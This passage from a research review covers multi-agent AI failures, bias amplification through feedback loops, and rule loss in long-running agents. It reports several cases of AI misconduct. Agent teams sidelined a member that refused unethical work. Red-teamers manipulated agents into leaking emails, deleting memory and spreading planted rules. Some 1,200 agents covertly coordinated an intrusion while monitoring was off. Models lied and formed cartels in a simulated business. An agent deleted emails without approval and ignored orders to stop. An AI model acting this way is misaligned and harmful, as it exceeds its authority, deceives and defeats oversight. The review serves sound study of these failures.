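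In another test, groups of agents did badly if they gave too little weight to what only one member knew. Groups of four discussed two options, such as two candidates for a job, and then voted. The facts known to all four favoured the worse option, and the facts that showed the other was better were scattered among them. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Across 400 episodes per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents were right about 85% of the time, while groups of the other models were right between 17% and 36% of the time, below the 50% expected from chance. Human groups make the same mistake, because discussion tends to settle on what everyone already knows.

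### Teams that work around a refusal

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether members of a team correct each other's ethical lapses. They used twelve tasks in which business goals conflicted with ethics. Ten were consulting assignments based on cases in which US agencies had accused companies of breaking the law. The researchers gave each task both to a single agent and to a team running on the same model. They scored the consulting proposals for business value and for how well they followed the principles Anthropic publishes for Claude.

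Teams of agents running on Opus 4.1 wrote more effective proposals than single agents, but scored 2.92 points lower on an ethics scale from 1 to 7. This was partly because single agents refused more often, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score. Without the refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points. Human raters who did not know which proposals came from teams also scored the teams lower.

Shen and colleagues found two main reasons in the transcripts. Agents working on a narrow part of a task lost sight of the ethical limits on the whole task, and agents that behaved well failed to correct those that did not. If one agent refused to take part, the others stopped emailing it and carried on, so its objection was unlikely to reach the final proposal. Simple review steps did not eliminate the gap.

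The researchers chose tasks to bring out such a conflict and do not claim that every model has the problem. Their comparison is still the most direct test of whether good behaviour carries over from one agent to several, because it uses the same model in both settings.

### Six agents and twenty researchers

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied six agents in a less controlled setting. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, through OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a model to memory, files and messaging. Each agent had an email account and could run commands on its own virtual machine. For two weeks in February, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents by email and on the chat platform Discord. The organisers encouraged the researchers to try to break the agents, and they found at least ten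 significant security breaches.

Most of the serious failures required an adversary. One researcher persuaded an agent to hand over a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him. Another impersonated an agent's owner and got the agent to delete its own memory files. Ordinary use also caused some problems. When an owner told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, it kept answering messages it had already answered, because nobody had told it when to stop.

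Only a few cases required more than one agent. In one, a researcher asked an agent to compare notes with another agent, Flux. Flux read its own messages in the shared channel, concluded that a second copy of itself had written them, and began posting its source code to compare with the supposed copy's. The confusion lasted about six minutes. The researcher was hoping to start an endless conversation, but nobody had tried to deceive Flux about its identity.

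In another case, a researcher acting as an adversary persuaded an agent to adopt a set of rules that he could secretly edit later. The agent then shared the rules with a second agent without being asked.

Agents could also make each other overconfident. Two agents received an email claiming that an impostor had taken over their owner's accounts. Both correctly judged it to be a trick, and each was reassured by the other's agreement. But they had checked by messaging one of the supposedly stolen accounts, so they would probably have reached the same conclusion if the warning had been true.

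Contact between agents sometimes helped. One agent warned another that a researcher's file requests looked like an attempt to probe their systems, and the second agent said it would stop complying. The researchers could not find this decision in the second agent's memory files, so it may not have lasted.

Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures can happen, and did not estimate how often they do. They also ignored OpenClaw's security advice against giving untrusted people direct access to an agent, so a careful company would avoid some of these breaches.

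### Coordination that nobody intended

In 2026, agents also worked together when their developer meant to keep them apart. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents found a way to communicate during a test of their hacking ability. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in a real intrusion into another company.

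In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a review for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson argues that being in a group made individual agents' failings worse. Some agents gave their peers' participation as a reason to continue, and used methods that others had shared. But Anderson adds that an agent was unlikely to find the messages unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had turned off its monitoring for the test and was using models that refused less often.

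This is weak evidence that agents which behave well alone will behave badly together, but better evidence that a group can spread existing misconduct. The second conclusion still needs caution, because Simon notes that some agents declined to join or challenged their peers, and that the investigators thought their automated analysis might overstate the coordination.

### How a population settles on a letter

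In incidents like these, it is hard to trace the group's behaviour back to individual choices. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) used a game simple enough to make this possible.

The game has 24 agents, all running on the same model. At each step, a program picks two at random, and each chooses a letter from the same list of ten without seeing the other's choice. Both agents gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they differ. Each agent remembers what it and its partners chose in its last five turns. Its instructions are to maximise its own points, and they describe only one partner, so nothing rewards agreement across the whole group.

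At first the agents rarely matched, but they tended to repeat letters that had produced a match, and one letter eventually became dominant. With three of the four models tested, the whole population was using a single letter by about round 15. Populations of 200 agents also reached agreement.

Some letters won far more often than others, although any letter would have served equally well. This happened even with models whose first choices showed no clear preference. To find out why, the researchers reduced the list to two letters, Q and M, and examined how a single agent running on Llama 3.1 responded to different memories. It chose M 50.8% of the time with no memory and 48.7% of the time after one turn, neither of which differs significantly from an even split. After two turns, it chose M 56.3% of the time.

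The table compares its responses to two-turn memories that are identical except that the letters are swapped. An agent with no preference would have the same figure in both columns.

| What the agent remembers | Chance of choosing M | Chance of choosing Q if the letters are swapped |
|---|---|---|
| It chose M and met Q, then chose Q and met M | 84.8% | 45.1% |
| It chose Q and met M, then both chose M | 100.0% | 99.6% |
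| Both chose M, then it chose M and met Q | 15.9% | 6.4% |
| Both chose M twice | 99.9% | 98.9% |

The four memories and their mirror images are about equally common at this stage, and the 56.3% is the average chance of choosing M across all eight. Agents that have failed to match twice account for nearly four fifths of the excess over 50%. After this stage, agents meet M more often, so they match on it and repeat it more often, which makes M more likely to win.

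Agents that always play one letter can also overturn an established convention of playing the other. The share of such agents needed ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may be reproducing material about such games from their training data. They described the game to 14 models, and most identified it as a coordination game and repeating a successful choice as a good strategy. In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues point out that the models they questioned all answered as if there were only one partner. If each pair kept using the first letter it matched on, it would be harder for the whole population to settle on one letter.

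The objection is somewhat persuasive about the agreement itself, which is not very surprising because a simple mathematical model of the game produces it without any language model. But the objection does not explain why the agents would favour M over Q, since knowing the theory of coordination games gives no reason to prefer either letter.

### Which of these outcomes are emergent?

Flint Ashery and colleagues call a convention emergent if it arises from local choices without a central authority. Under the stricter definition, emergent behaviour cannot be found in any one part. The preference for M does not fully meet that definition, because the researchers found its source by giving a single agent two turns of memory. However, they could not have predicted from that agent alone which letter would win a particular run.

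Several of Anthropic's results are also predictable from the behaviour of one agent. Running the same agent alone 30 times would probably reveal the branch name it chooses most often. Anyone who knew how often one agent asked for a slot, and how many slots there were, could predict that many such agents would flood the system. The test with the lying informant involved only one real agent.

The fight over the server program is harder to classify. A test against a scripted rival might well show that an agent is willing to sabotage others, but whether the fight ends in a lockout, a truce or a contest depends on how the other agents respond.

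The voting groups and the consulting teams are the clearest examples of behaviour that appears only when agents interact, because their failures come from dividing up the facts or the work. A single agent votes correctly when it has all the facts, and it is more likely to refuse the assignment when it is given the whole of it. Even so, a tester could use one real agent, surround it with scripted colleagues, and see whether it insists on a fact that only it knows.

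A sufficiently inventive test of a single agent could therefore predict many of these outcomes. The usual test, in which the agent starts with an empty memory and runs alone, would miss most of them. To design the better test, testers have to know which memories or other agents to include. In the case of Q and M, the researchers learned this only after watching whole populations play.

### What better instructions can fix

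A sceptic could say that many of these are failures of management. The three agents fought because Anthropic gave them contradictory orders, and telling them all to use the same language would have removed the cause. Drivers with the same rulebook would pull over to the same side. The voting groups would do much better if they pooled their facts, as the single agent's nearly perfect score shows. The agent that kept answering old emails improved after its owner restricted it to unread ones.

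These remedies work well when somebody knows what is wrong and has authority over every agent. But two departments may give contradictory orders without noticing, and agents from different companies have no common manager.

Clear roles did not always help either. In an Anthropic experiment, groups of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a fantasy game. Some groups could organise themselves, some had prescribed teams, and some had a chief executive who assigned the work. The structure made little difference, and all the games were bad. The choice of model mattered more. Agents running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed hundreds of conflicting code changes that never made it into the game. Those running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided such conflicts mainly by rarely editing each other's files. Only agents running on Sonnet 5 both shared files and got most of their changes accepted.

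Fixing one failure can make another worse. An agent that is more sceptical of its peers will be harder to fool with false reports, but it may also dismiss the only one with the decisive fact. Anderson sees the same problem in training. Agents that learn to defer to other agents may coordinate well but collude too readily, while agents that learn to resist others may turn to conflict. According to Anderson, Anthropic attributed Claude's lies and cartels in the simulated vending business partly to training meant to make it resist hostile agents.

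## How a small bias grows

A small bias may be invisible in any single decision, whereas an investigator can find sabotage or price fixing from the traces they leave in agents' messages. The total effect of a bias depends on how many decisions share it and on whether each decision influences the next.

### Repetition alone

Suppose each decision has a bias (average error) b and a random error with standard deviation s. After n decisions, the bias adds up to n × b. The random errors, if they are independent, typically total only about s × √n. The two totals are equal when n = (s/b)².

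For example, an agent might undercharge by 0.1% on average, with a random spread of 2%. The accumulated bias overtakes the accumulated random error after (2/0.1)² = 400 sales. If every item costs $10, the bias loses one cent per sale, while the random error is around 20 cents. After 100 sales, the bias has cost $1 and the random errors typically add up to $2 in either direction. After 10,000 sales, the bias has cost $100 and the random errors typically add up to $20. After a million, the totals are $10,000 from bias and $200 from random error.

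The calculation assumes that the random errors are independent. If many copies of one model misread the same price list, their errors add up like a bias for as long as the list is in use.

### Feedback

Feedback can make the error in each decision grow as well. Let d be the gap between what an agent does and what it should do. If each round of decisions carries over a share a of the last gap and adds a new error b, then:

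d(next) = a × d + b

A shop agent that sets its prices partly from its own past prices can carry earlier errors forward. If d is the current gap between its price and the correct one, the next gap is roughly ad + b, where a is the share of the gap carried forward and b is the error added at each step. When a is between 0 and 1, the gap levels off at d = b/(1 − a). With a = 0.9 and b = 0.5 percentage points, it levels off at 5 points, ten times the initial error. When a is 1 or more, the gap grows without limit.

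| Round | a = 0 | a = 0.5 | a = 0.9 | a = 1 | a = 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.97 | 2.05 | 2.5 | 2.76 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 3.26 | 5.0 | 6.29 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 4.39 | 10.0 | 16.5 |
| Settles at | 0.5 | 1.0 | 5.0 | never | never |

After five rounds, the gaps for a = 0.9 and a = 1.05 are still less than a point apart, even though only the first will settle.

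Under this formula, a one-off correction wears off. If somebody resets the gap to zero but a stays at 0.9, the gap grows back to more than half its final size within seven rounds. Halving b would halve the final gap, and so would cutting a from 0.9 to 0.8.

In practice, a and b can change over time, and most gaps have a natural limit. The formula is most useful for comparing the ways a system's outputs can affect its later inputs.

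### Outcomes seen only for the chosen option

An agent that always buys from one supplier learns how that supplier performs but nothing about the others. Similarly, employers don't learn how the applicants they reject would have performed.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) presents a mathematical model of software that uses crime records to decide where police patrol. The simplest version has one officer and two areas, A and B. Balls in an urn represent the recorded crimes, red for A and black for B. Each day the software draws a ball at random, puts it back, and sends the officer to the matching area. If the officer finds a crime there, the software adds another ball of that colour, which makes the area slightly more likely to be chosen again.

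Suppose crime is equally common in both areas. The share of red balls eventually settles at a level that depends on luck and on the starting balls. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final split is equally likely, including very uneven ones. The software never detects that the crime rates are equal, because an area with few patrols produces few records.

If a patrol finds a crime 10% of the time in area A and 11% of the time in area B, the model eventually sends nearly every patrol to B. Each crime found in an area makes the model more likely to send patrols there, so the small difference compounds. Similarly, of two savings accounts, the one with the higher interest rate eventually holds nearly all the money.

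This can take an extremely long time, though. Under the model's growth rule, an urn that starts with 100 balls of each colour would need to grow to more than three trillion balls before B's share reached 90%. The process is much faster when the crime rates differ more, or when the software discards old records. Ensign and colleagues simulated two areas of Oakland, California, using estimates of drug use, and gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing every round. Over 1,000 simulated days, the patrols converged on the busier area, even though that area should have received only 56.7% of them.

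Residents' crime reports weaken the loop, because people can report a crime where there is no patrol. Ensign and colleagues stress that these reports do not remove the problem, but under their formula the reports can make it much smaller. If reports and officers' discoveries count equally, the busier Oakland area receives about 60% of patrols, an error of about 3 percentage points instead of 43. This assumes that residents report crime at its true rate everywhere, and the researchers cite considerable evidence that residents do not.

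The researchers' remedy is to discard some of the crimes that officers discover. If 90% of patrols go to A, the software ignores 90% of the crimes officers find in A and 10% of those they find in B, which cancels the effect of the uneven patrols. The simulated patrols then settled at about the right split. The researchers also filtered the data going into a version of PredPol, a commercial policing program, and its predictions moved towards the right split too, although they remained noisy. These results all come from simulations, which show how such a loop could work but don't measure how much it has distorted policing in a real city.

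### Predictions that change what they predict

A bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes the loan harder to repay. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to introduce "performative" predictions, which influence the outcome they predict.

As a hypothetical example, suppose 8% of a group would default if the bank predicted no risk, and each percentage point of predicted risk adds 0.2 points to the actual default rate. If the bank predicts 8%, 9.6% will default. If it retrains its model on that result and predicts 9.6%, 9.92% will default. With repeated retraining, the predicted and actual rates converge to 8/(1 − 0.2) = 10%. This is the same formula as before, except that d is now the whole default rate at zero predicted risk.

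At that point, the predictions match the outcomes perfectly, so an accuracy check would not reveal that the bank's own interest rates cause a fifth of the defaults.

Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if retraining it on the data it produces gives the same model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases in which a stable model is arbitrarily worse than the best available one. A bank could be in a similar position if lower interest rates would reduce defaults and increase profit, because retraining would never lead it to try them.

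Repeated retraining does not always settle on a stable model either. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does if a small change in the model causes a small enough change in the data, and if the measure of error meets some technical conditions. In one of their counterexamples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least one half, and 1 whenever it predicts less. Each retrained model then gets the next outcome completely wrong, and the predictions alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

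*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) considers strong feedback, using the example of a video site that displays a video more prominently if it expects people to watch it for longer. How long they watch then depends partly on the video's quality and partly on the site's prediction. If the strength of this feedback, β, is below 1, retraining eventually multiplies the effect of quality by 1/(1 − β). If β is above 1, the predictions grow without limit.

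Hardt shows that a penalty on large predictions can prevent this. With a penalty of δ, the feedback carried from one round to the next falls from β to β/(1 + δ). For instance, a penalty of 1 reduces a feedback of 1.5 to 0.75, and the predictions settle at values proportional to the videos' quality.

That is reassuring only if the data that doesn't depend on the model is unbiased. If viewers prefer some presenters for reasons unrelated to quality, retraining magnifies that preference in the same way.

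### Models trained on their own output

Text from language models ends up online, where later models may train on it. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes how successive models can reflect the original data less and less accurately, starting with the loss of rare content. The paper calls this model collapse. Suppose 1% of the original texts mention a particular illness, and each model learns only from 100 texts written by the previous one. The chance that none of the 100 mentions the illness is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and if that happens, no later model in the chain can learn about it.

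Chance alone can cause this, even without an initial bias, but the result has a consistent direction because common cases displace rare ones. Shumailov and colleagues add that a model's limited capacity and imperfect training can make the errors worse.

In their main experiment, researchers trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new version on text generated by the previous one. The models' perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict real text, worsened by 20 to 28 points. When each round included 10% of the original text, performance deteriorated only slightly.

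Error depends heavily on whether new text replaces the old text or is added to it. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, trained small language models on simple children's stories in both ways. Error rose from round to round when each batch replaced the last, but held steady or fell when the batches were all kept along with the original stories.

A simpler mathematical model also explains the difference. If each round's data replaces the earlier data, every round adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. If the data accumulates, the newest batch is a shrinking share of it, and round i adds error in proportion to 1/i². The total then never exceeds about 1.65 times the error from the first round.

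Researchers still disagree about how much real data is enough to prevent model collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse, but *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that models can avoid it under standard statistical assumptions even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero. The same paper also constructs artificial cases where those assumptions fail and collapse happens arbitrarily fast.

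#### Does bias between groups grow too?

A model can lose rare words without becoming less fair, so bias has to be tested separately. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a small model on professional biographies the model had written. They then scored the gap in how well it recognised the right occupation in men's and women's biographies across 28 professions, with a higher score meaning a larger gap.

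In some experiments, the model continued a real biography from its first 30 tokens, and in others it wrote a whole one after seeing three examples. Separately, each round of training either continued with the latest model or started afresh.

| Round | Latest model, real openings | Latest model, examples | Fresh start, real openings | Fresh start, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (human text only) | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
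| 1 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 17.5 | 16.4 |
| 2 | 15.4 | 18.8 | 17.4 | 16.4 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 15.6 | 14.2 | 18.2 |
| 4 | 20.4 | 13.9 | 18.3 | 19.7 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 13.5 | 17.9 | 18.9 |

The gap rose in the first round in all four settings, and after five rounds it was still well above its starting point in three of them. It seems to rise and then level off rather than keep growing, although the figures vary so much that it is hard to tell. In the fourth setting, the gap returned to its starting point, and the model had also become worse at recognising occupations.

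Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before the usual signs of collapse appear. The first-round results support this, since scores on a general knowledge test had barely moved in most settings. But by the fifth round, that score had dropped from 42% to 32% in the setting with the largest increase in bias. The model's perplexity on its own training text improved throughout, so a developer who watched only that measure would have missed both the growing bias and the falling test score.

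Broader experiments suggest that biases usually don't grow. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave models one of seven traits, such as flattery, superstitious optimism or contempt for people, and trained each generation on the previous one's output. They counted a trait as amplified if it rose by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. When the models trained on documents, this happened in only 12 of 270 trials. More often, the trait stayed the same or faded.

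Amplification was also fragile. In one case, superstitious optimism grew when the first model learned it from 24 examples, but almost vanished by the sixth round when there were 26. A trait could also grow so strong that the model became useless. One model scored nearly the maximum for superstitious optimism because it answered mostly in lucky emojis.

Traits grew reliably in one setup, where the researchers kept training the same model and taught it in each round to prefer its latest answers to those of the original model. This imitates a company that keeps updating a chatbot because users like its recent style. When each round started again from the original model, the traits mostly stopped growing.

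In the feedback formula, most of these trials behaved as if b were zero and a were 1 or less, so the trait persisted or faded. But preference training adds a new b in the same direction every round. A company can therefore reduce the risk by rebuilding from an earlier version instead of repeatedly updating the latest one. This may not be enough, because the gender gap in Proskurina and colleagues' experiment also rose in the runs with a fresh start.

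A similar loop can form within a single answer, since a language model reads its own earlier words as it writes. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) reports that models become more confident about repeating a passage the longer they repeat it. In one test, making one training example in a thousand repetitive was enough to produce this effect.

### People who pick up a system's bias

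People can also carry a bias from one round to the next. Glickman and Sharot (2024) traced this in three steps in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*.

Researchers first showed 50 people groups of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the groups were sadder, but the participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition model on these answers, and it classified 65% of new groups as more sad. Finally, 50 new participants judged faces, saw the model's answer after each judgement, and could then change their own answer.

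For comparison, the researchers ran the same chain with people in place of the model.

| Share of "more sad" answers | With an AI model | With people only |
|---|---|---|
| First participants | 53.1% | 53.1% |
| Model or people trained on their answers | 65.3% | 54.8% |
| New participants beforehand | 49.9% | 50.6% |
| New participants during the exchange | 56.3% | 51.5% |

With the AI model, the new participants' bias grew over the session, and by the last block of trials they answered "more sad" 61% of the time. These figures count only the answers they gave before seeing the model's answer for the same faces, so they had learned to see the faces as sadder and were not merely copying the model. In the chain without AI, the bias did not increase significantly.

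The model exaggerated the bias because the people's answers were so inconsistent. When the researchers trained it on correct answers, after switching enough of them to create a 3-point bias, it reproduced a 3-point bias. It answered "more sad" every time when they trained it on random answers with the same 3-point bias. If the faces don't help predict the answer, always choosing the more common answer matches the training data best.

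Beliefs about AI mattered as well. When participants thought the model was another person, they reached only 55% in the last block. Participants were also bad at noticing the model's influence. In a separate task about moving dots, a biased algorithm affected people as much as an accurate one did, but they thought the accurate one had affected them more.

The effect also appeared with the image generator Stable Diffusion. When Glickman and Sharot asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85% of the results showed white men. Participants picked a white man as most likely to be a financial manager 32% of the time before seeing these images and 38% of the time afterwards. A control group that looked at abstract patterns showed no such increase.

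These experiments show bias passing from people to AI and from AI back to people, but they cover only one cycle. Nobody trained a second model on the new participants' answers, so the experiments cannot show whether the bias would keep growing. They also did not measure how long it lasts. AI advice does not always make people worse, since people who worked with an accurate algorithm in the dots task became more accurate themselves.

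*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) analysed real conversations with chatbots and found sudden, lasting drops in the variety of ideas in users' messages after new GPT versions were released. It interprets these drops as a sign of a feedback loop between people and AI. The evidence is suggestive, but a new version can also change who uses a chatbot and for what, and less variety does not necessarily mean more error.

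*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found evidence against the idea that people are adopting AI models' biases. It compared the errors of AI models and human forecasters across types of question. The correlation between them fell from 0.87 before ChatGPT appeared to −0.28 afterwards, but it should have risen if people were adopting the models' biases. The high earlier correlation suggests that the models had inherited biases people already had. The mix of questions may also have changed, so the drop does not prove that the models had no influence.

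### When a bias does not grow

The argument that a small error will become a large one has three premises: that the errors are in the same direction, that outputs affect later inputs, and that nothing from outside corrects the errors.

Feedback amplifies errors much less when they have no shared direction. With a = 0.9, a constant bias grows tenfold, while the typical size of random errors grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − a²), or about 2.3. The policing model is an exception. When crime was equally common in both areas, a few chance draws at the start could make a lopsided pattern permanent. Random errors can therefore create a lasting bias if the system keeps treating its early results as evidence.

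If an agent's outputs do not affect its later inputs, a is zero and the bias stays at b, though its total effect still accumulates. An agent with a fixed model and no record of its decisions is close to this case, but its outputs can still affect its later inputs if customers or staff adjust to what it does.

Corrections from outside can be very effective. Suppose a share r of the data in each round is fresh and unbiased, so that only the remaining 1 − r carries the gap forward:

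d(next) = (1 − r) × (a × d + b)

In this model, with a = 0.9 and b = 0.5, a 10% share of fresh data reduces the final gap from 5 points to about 2.4, and a 50% share reduces it to less than half a point. A 10% share also stops the gap from growing forever when a = 1.05, though a gap of about 8 points remains.

Independent data is hard to find. If people have absorbed a system's bias, their next answers can't cleanly correct it. Letting users choose the best outputs for training doesn't reliably correct it either. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) cites research in which such choices had a stronger, weaker or opposite effect once several models trained on one another's output.

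An organisation can also collect new data through exploration, which means sometimes deliberately choosing an option the system would not have picked. In the policing model with equal crime rates, an officer who chose an area at random every day would learn that the rates are equal. Discarding records in proportion to patrols also requires some exploration, because it provides no information about an area that nobody visits. But the untested option is sometimes worse. A shop can limit its loss by trying a new supplier with one small order, whereas a bank that lends at random may lose a lot of money.

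Some feedback loops damp errors. In Hardt's example, a traffic forecast sends drivers to a clear road, which then fills up. In this case a is negative, because a high prediction lowers the next outcome. With a = −0.5 and b = 0.5, the gap settles at a third of a point, which is less than the initial error. But if the reaction is so strong that a falls below −1, each correction overshoots by more than the last. Orders in supply chains can swing in a similar way.

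People sometimes correct themselves too. Before any AI was involved, Glickman and Sharot's first participants answered "more sad" 57% of the time in their first block of trials but 52% after that.

### Estimating the strength of a loop

None of these experiments measured *a* for an AI agent in live use, so the formulas cannot yet predict how far a deployed agent's bias will grow. Hardt shows that, if *a* and *b* are constant, two rounds of retraining are enough to work out *a*, which is the ratio of one change in the gap to the change before it. If the gap measures 0.5, 0.95 and then 1.355 points, the changes are 0.45 and 0.405, so *a* = 0.9 and the gap will settle at 5 points.

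A company could use this to forecast a problem long before it reached full size, but only with very precise measurements. If the middle figure were 1.0 instead of 0.95, the estimate of *a* would fall to 0.71 and the predicted gap would level off at about 2.2 points. If it were 0.9, the estimate would rise to 1.14 and the predicted gap would grow without limit.

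## How an agent's behaviour drifts during long use

A company that deploys an agent usually doesn't change the model's parameters, so the same model is running on day 1 and day 200. The agent's behaviour can still change, because a language model's answer depends on the text it receives, and that text changes as the agent works. When the text includes records the agent wrote earlier, those records can influence what it writes next, creating a feedback loop.

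### What changes around a fixed model

Each time the model chooses an action, it reads what it wrote and did earlier, and language models tend to continue patterns in what they read. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction* (Yao, 2026), a conceptual paper without data, argues that a chatbot's guesses about its user stay in the conversation and shape its later guesses.

Notes carry the same effect from one session to the next. An agent that starts the day with an empty context window may read a file it wrote the day before, and it has no easy way to tell a mistake in that file from a fact. Within a session, when a long history approaches the limit of the context window, the software replaces the older part with a short summary. Developers call this step compaction. The summary tends to keep the current task and may leave out a rule that somebody stated early in the session.

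People also update the agent's tools, business rules or underlying model. A single update usually causes a sudden change, but a series of small ones can move the agent far from its approved behaviour.

In other cases the agent stays the same and its environment drifts, as with the café that kept ordering 100 loaves while sales fell. An owner can tell the two apart by saving old cases and rerunning them on the current agent. If its answers have changed, the agent has drifted, and the owner can find the cause by changing one part at a time, for example by clearing its memory or restoring the earlier model. If its answers are the same but its results on new cases are worse, the environment has probably changed.

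### A refund limit that disappears

Suppose a shop owner tells an agent on day 1 to pay refunds of up to $50 and to ask about anything larger. On day 4 the history gets too long, and the summary that replaces it omits the $50 limit, keeping only that the agent "handles refunds and checks large ones with the owner". On day 9 the agent writes notes for a new session and records only that customers appreciate quick refunds. On day 10 a customer asks for a $180 refund, and the agent pays it without asking the owner.

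No software failed. The summary was short and readable, the notes saved correctly and the payment went through. *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops* (Hafez, Nazeri and Wei, 2026) describes this kind of loss, in which information disappears between stages while every component reports success. One measure they propose compares what one stage returns with what the next receives, and this comparison might have exposed the missing limit. They have not yet tested whether it catches such faults, because the conversations they analysed contained none.

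If ten customers a week ask for refunds of more than $50, averaging $80, and the owner would have refused half of them, the missing rule costs $400 a week, or $20,800 a year. The weekly loss can grow if the agent treats its own large refunds as precedents.

A reviewer who compared the refund with the agent's notes would find nothing wrong, because the notes contain no limit. The reviewer would need the owner's original instruction to catch the error.

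### Rules lost in summaries

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested whether agents still follow rules after software summarises their history. In each test, an agent received a rule, then a long stretch of harmless work, then a request that would break the rule. The rules included a ban on emailing people outside the company and a $100 limit on purchases. While the rule remained in the text, none of the seven models broke it. After a single summary, they broke it in 30% of runs on average, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. For the purchase limit, the rule closest to the refund example, the rate rose by 43 percentage points.

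Violations of company-specific rules rose by 50 points, but violations of general safety norms rose by only 6. A model may refuse to reveal a customer's social security number because of its training, even without instructions to refuse, but that training doesn't cover a particular shop's $50 refund limit.

GLM-5.1 always followed the rule when it could read the full history of about 5,900 tokens, so the length of the text alone did not explain the result. It broke the rule in 60% of runs when it received a summary that omitted the rule, and in none when Chen put the rule back into the same summary.

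Chen also had one model write the summary and another act on it. The table gives the share of runs in which the acting model broke a company-specific rule, with 15 runs for each pair.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM's good record evidently depended on its own summaries, since it broke the rule about half the time when it worked from another model's. The choice of summariser made a larger difference than the choice of acting model, and a company that tests only the acting model would miss that effect. The acting model also mattered, since results with DeepSeek's summaries ranged from 33% to 93% depending on which model acted. Chen therefore goes too far in concluding that the failure comes from the summariser and not the agent.

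Repeated summaries make it more likely that a rule is lost. In Chen's tests, the violation rate reached 78% after four rounds. If each summary has a 70% chance of keeping a rule, for instance, the rule's chance of surviving four summaries is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. Once no copy remains, later summaries cannot restore it.

Chen deliberately used short summaries, so these rates are not forecasts for every deployment. With a 300-word limit, 88% of summaries kept the rule and agents broke it in 7% of runs. With a 15-word limit, only 23% of summaries kept the rule and agents broke it in 28% of runs. The problem also appeared in memory software that developers already use. With LangMem's summariser, DeepSeek broke the rule in 19 of 20 runs.

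The remedy is simple if someone knows which rules matter. Chen's software copied the rule word for word into the agent's context after every summary. This took about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero, and in a separate test agents still completed 99% of the permitted actions. Putting the rule in the system prompt, which the software did not summarise, also worked. Unwritten expectations are harder to protect because there is no text to copy.

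A similar failure seems to have happened in live use. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. The agent began deleting emails anyway. Yue wrote that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that the agent "lost my original instruction" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

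Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that the agent had worked for weeks on a test inbox. If Yue is right about the cause, longer testing on an inbox that small might never have revealed the problem. The lost instruction doesn't explain, however, why the agent carried on after Yue repeatedly told it to stop. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes an attempt to delete emails.

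Models can also fail to follow an instruction even when it has not been lost in a summary. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, in internal use, the company's models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs. Training them to remember helped, although OpenAI gives no figures.

### Agents that lose sight of their goal

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, define goal drift as an agent's tendency to deviate from its original objective over time. They had agents manage a simulated investment fund with a goal such as reducing the carbon emissions of its portfolio. News articles and emails from staff and investors pushed the agent towards a competing goal, such as profit, without ordering it to switch. If an agent put 80% of its budget into shares suited to its original goal without this pressure and 60% with it,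 its drift score would be 0.2.

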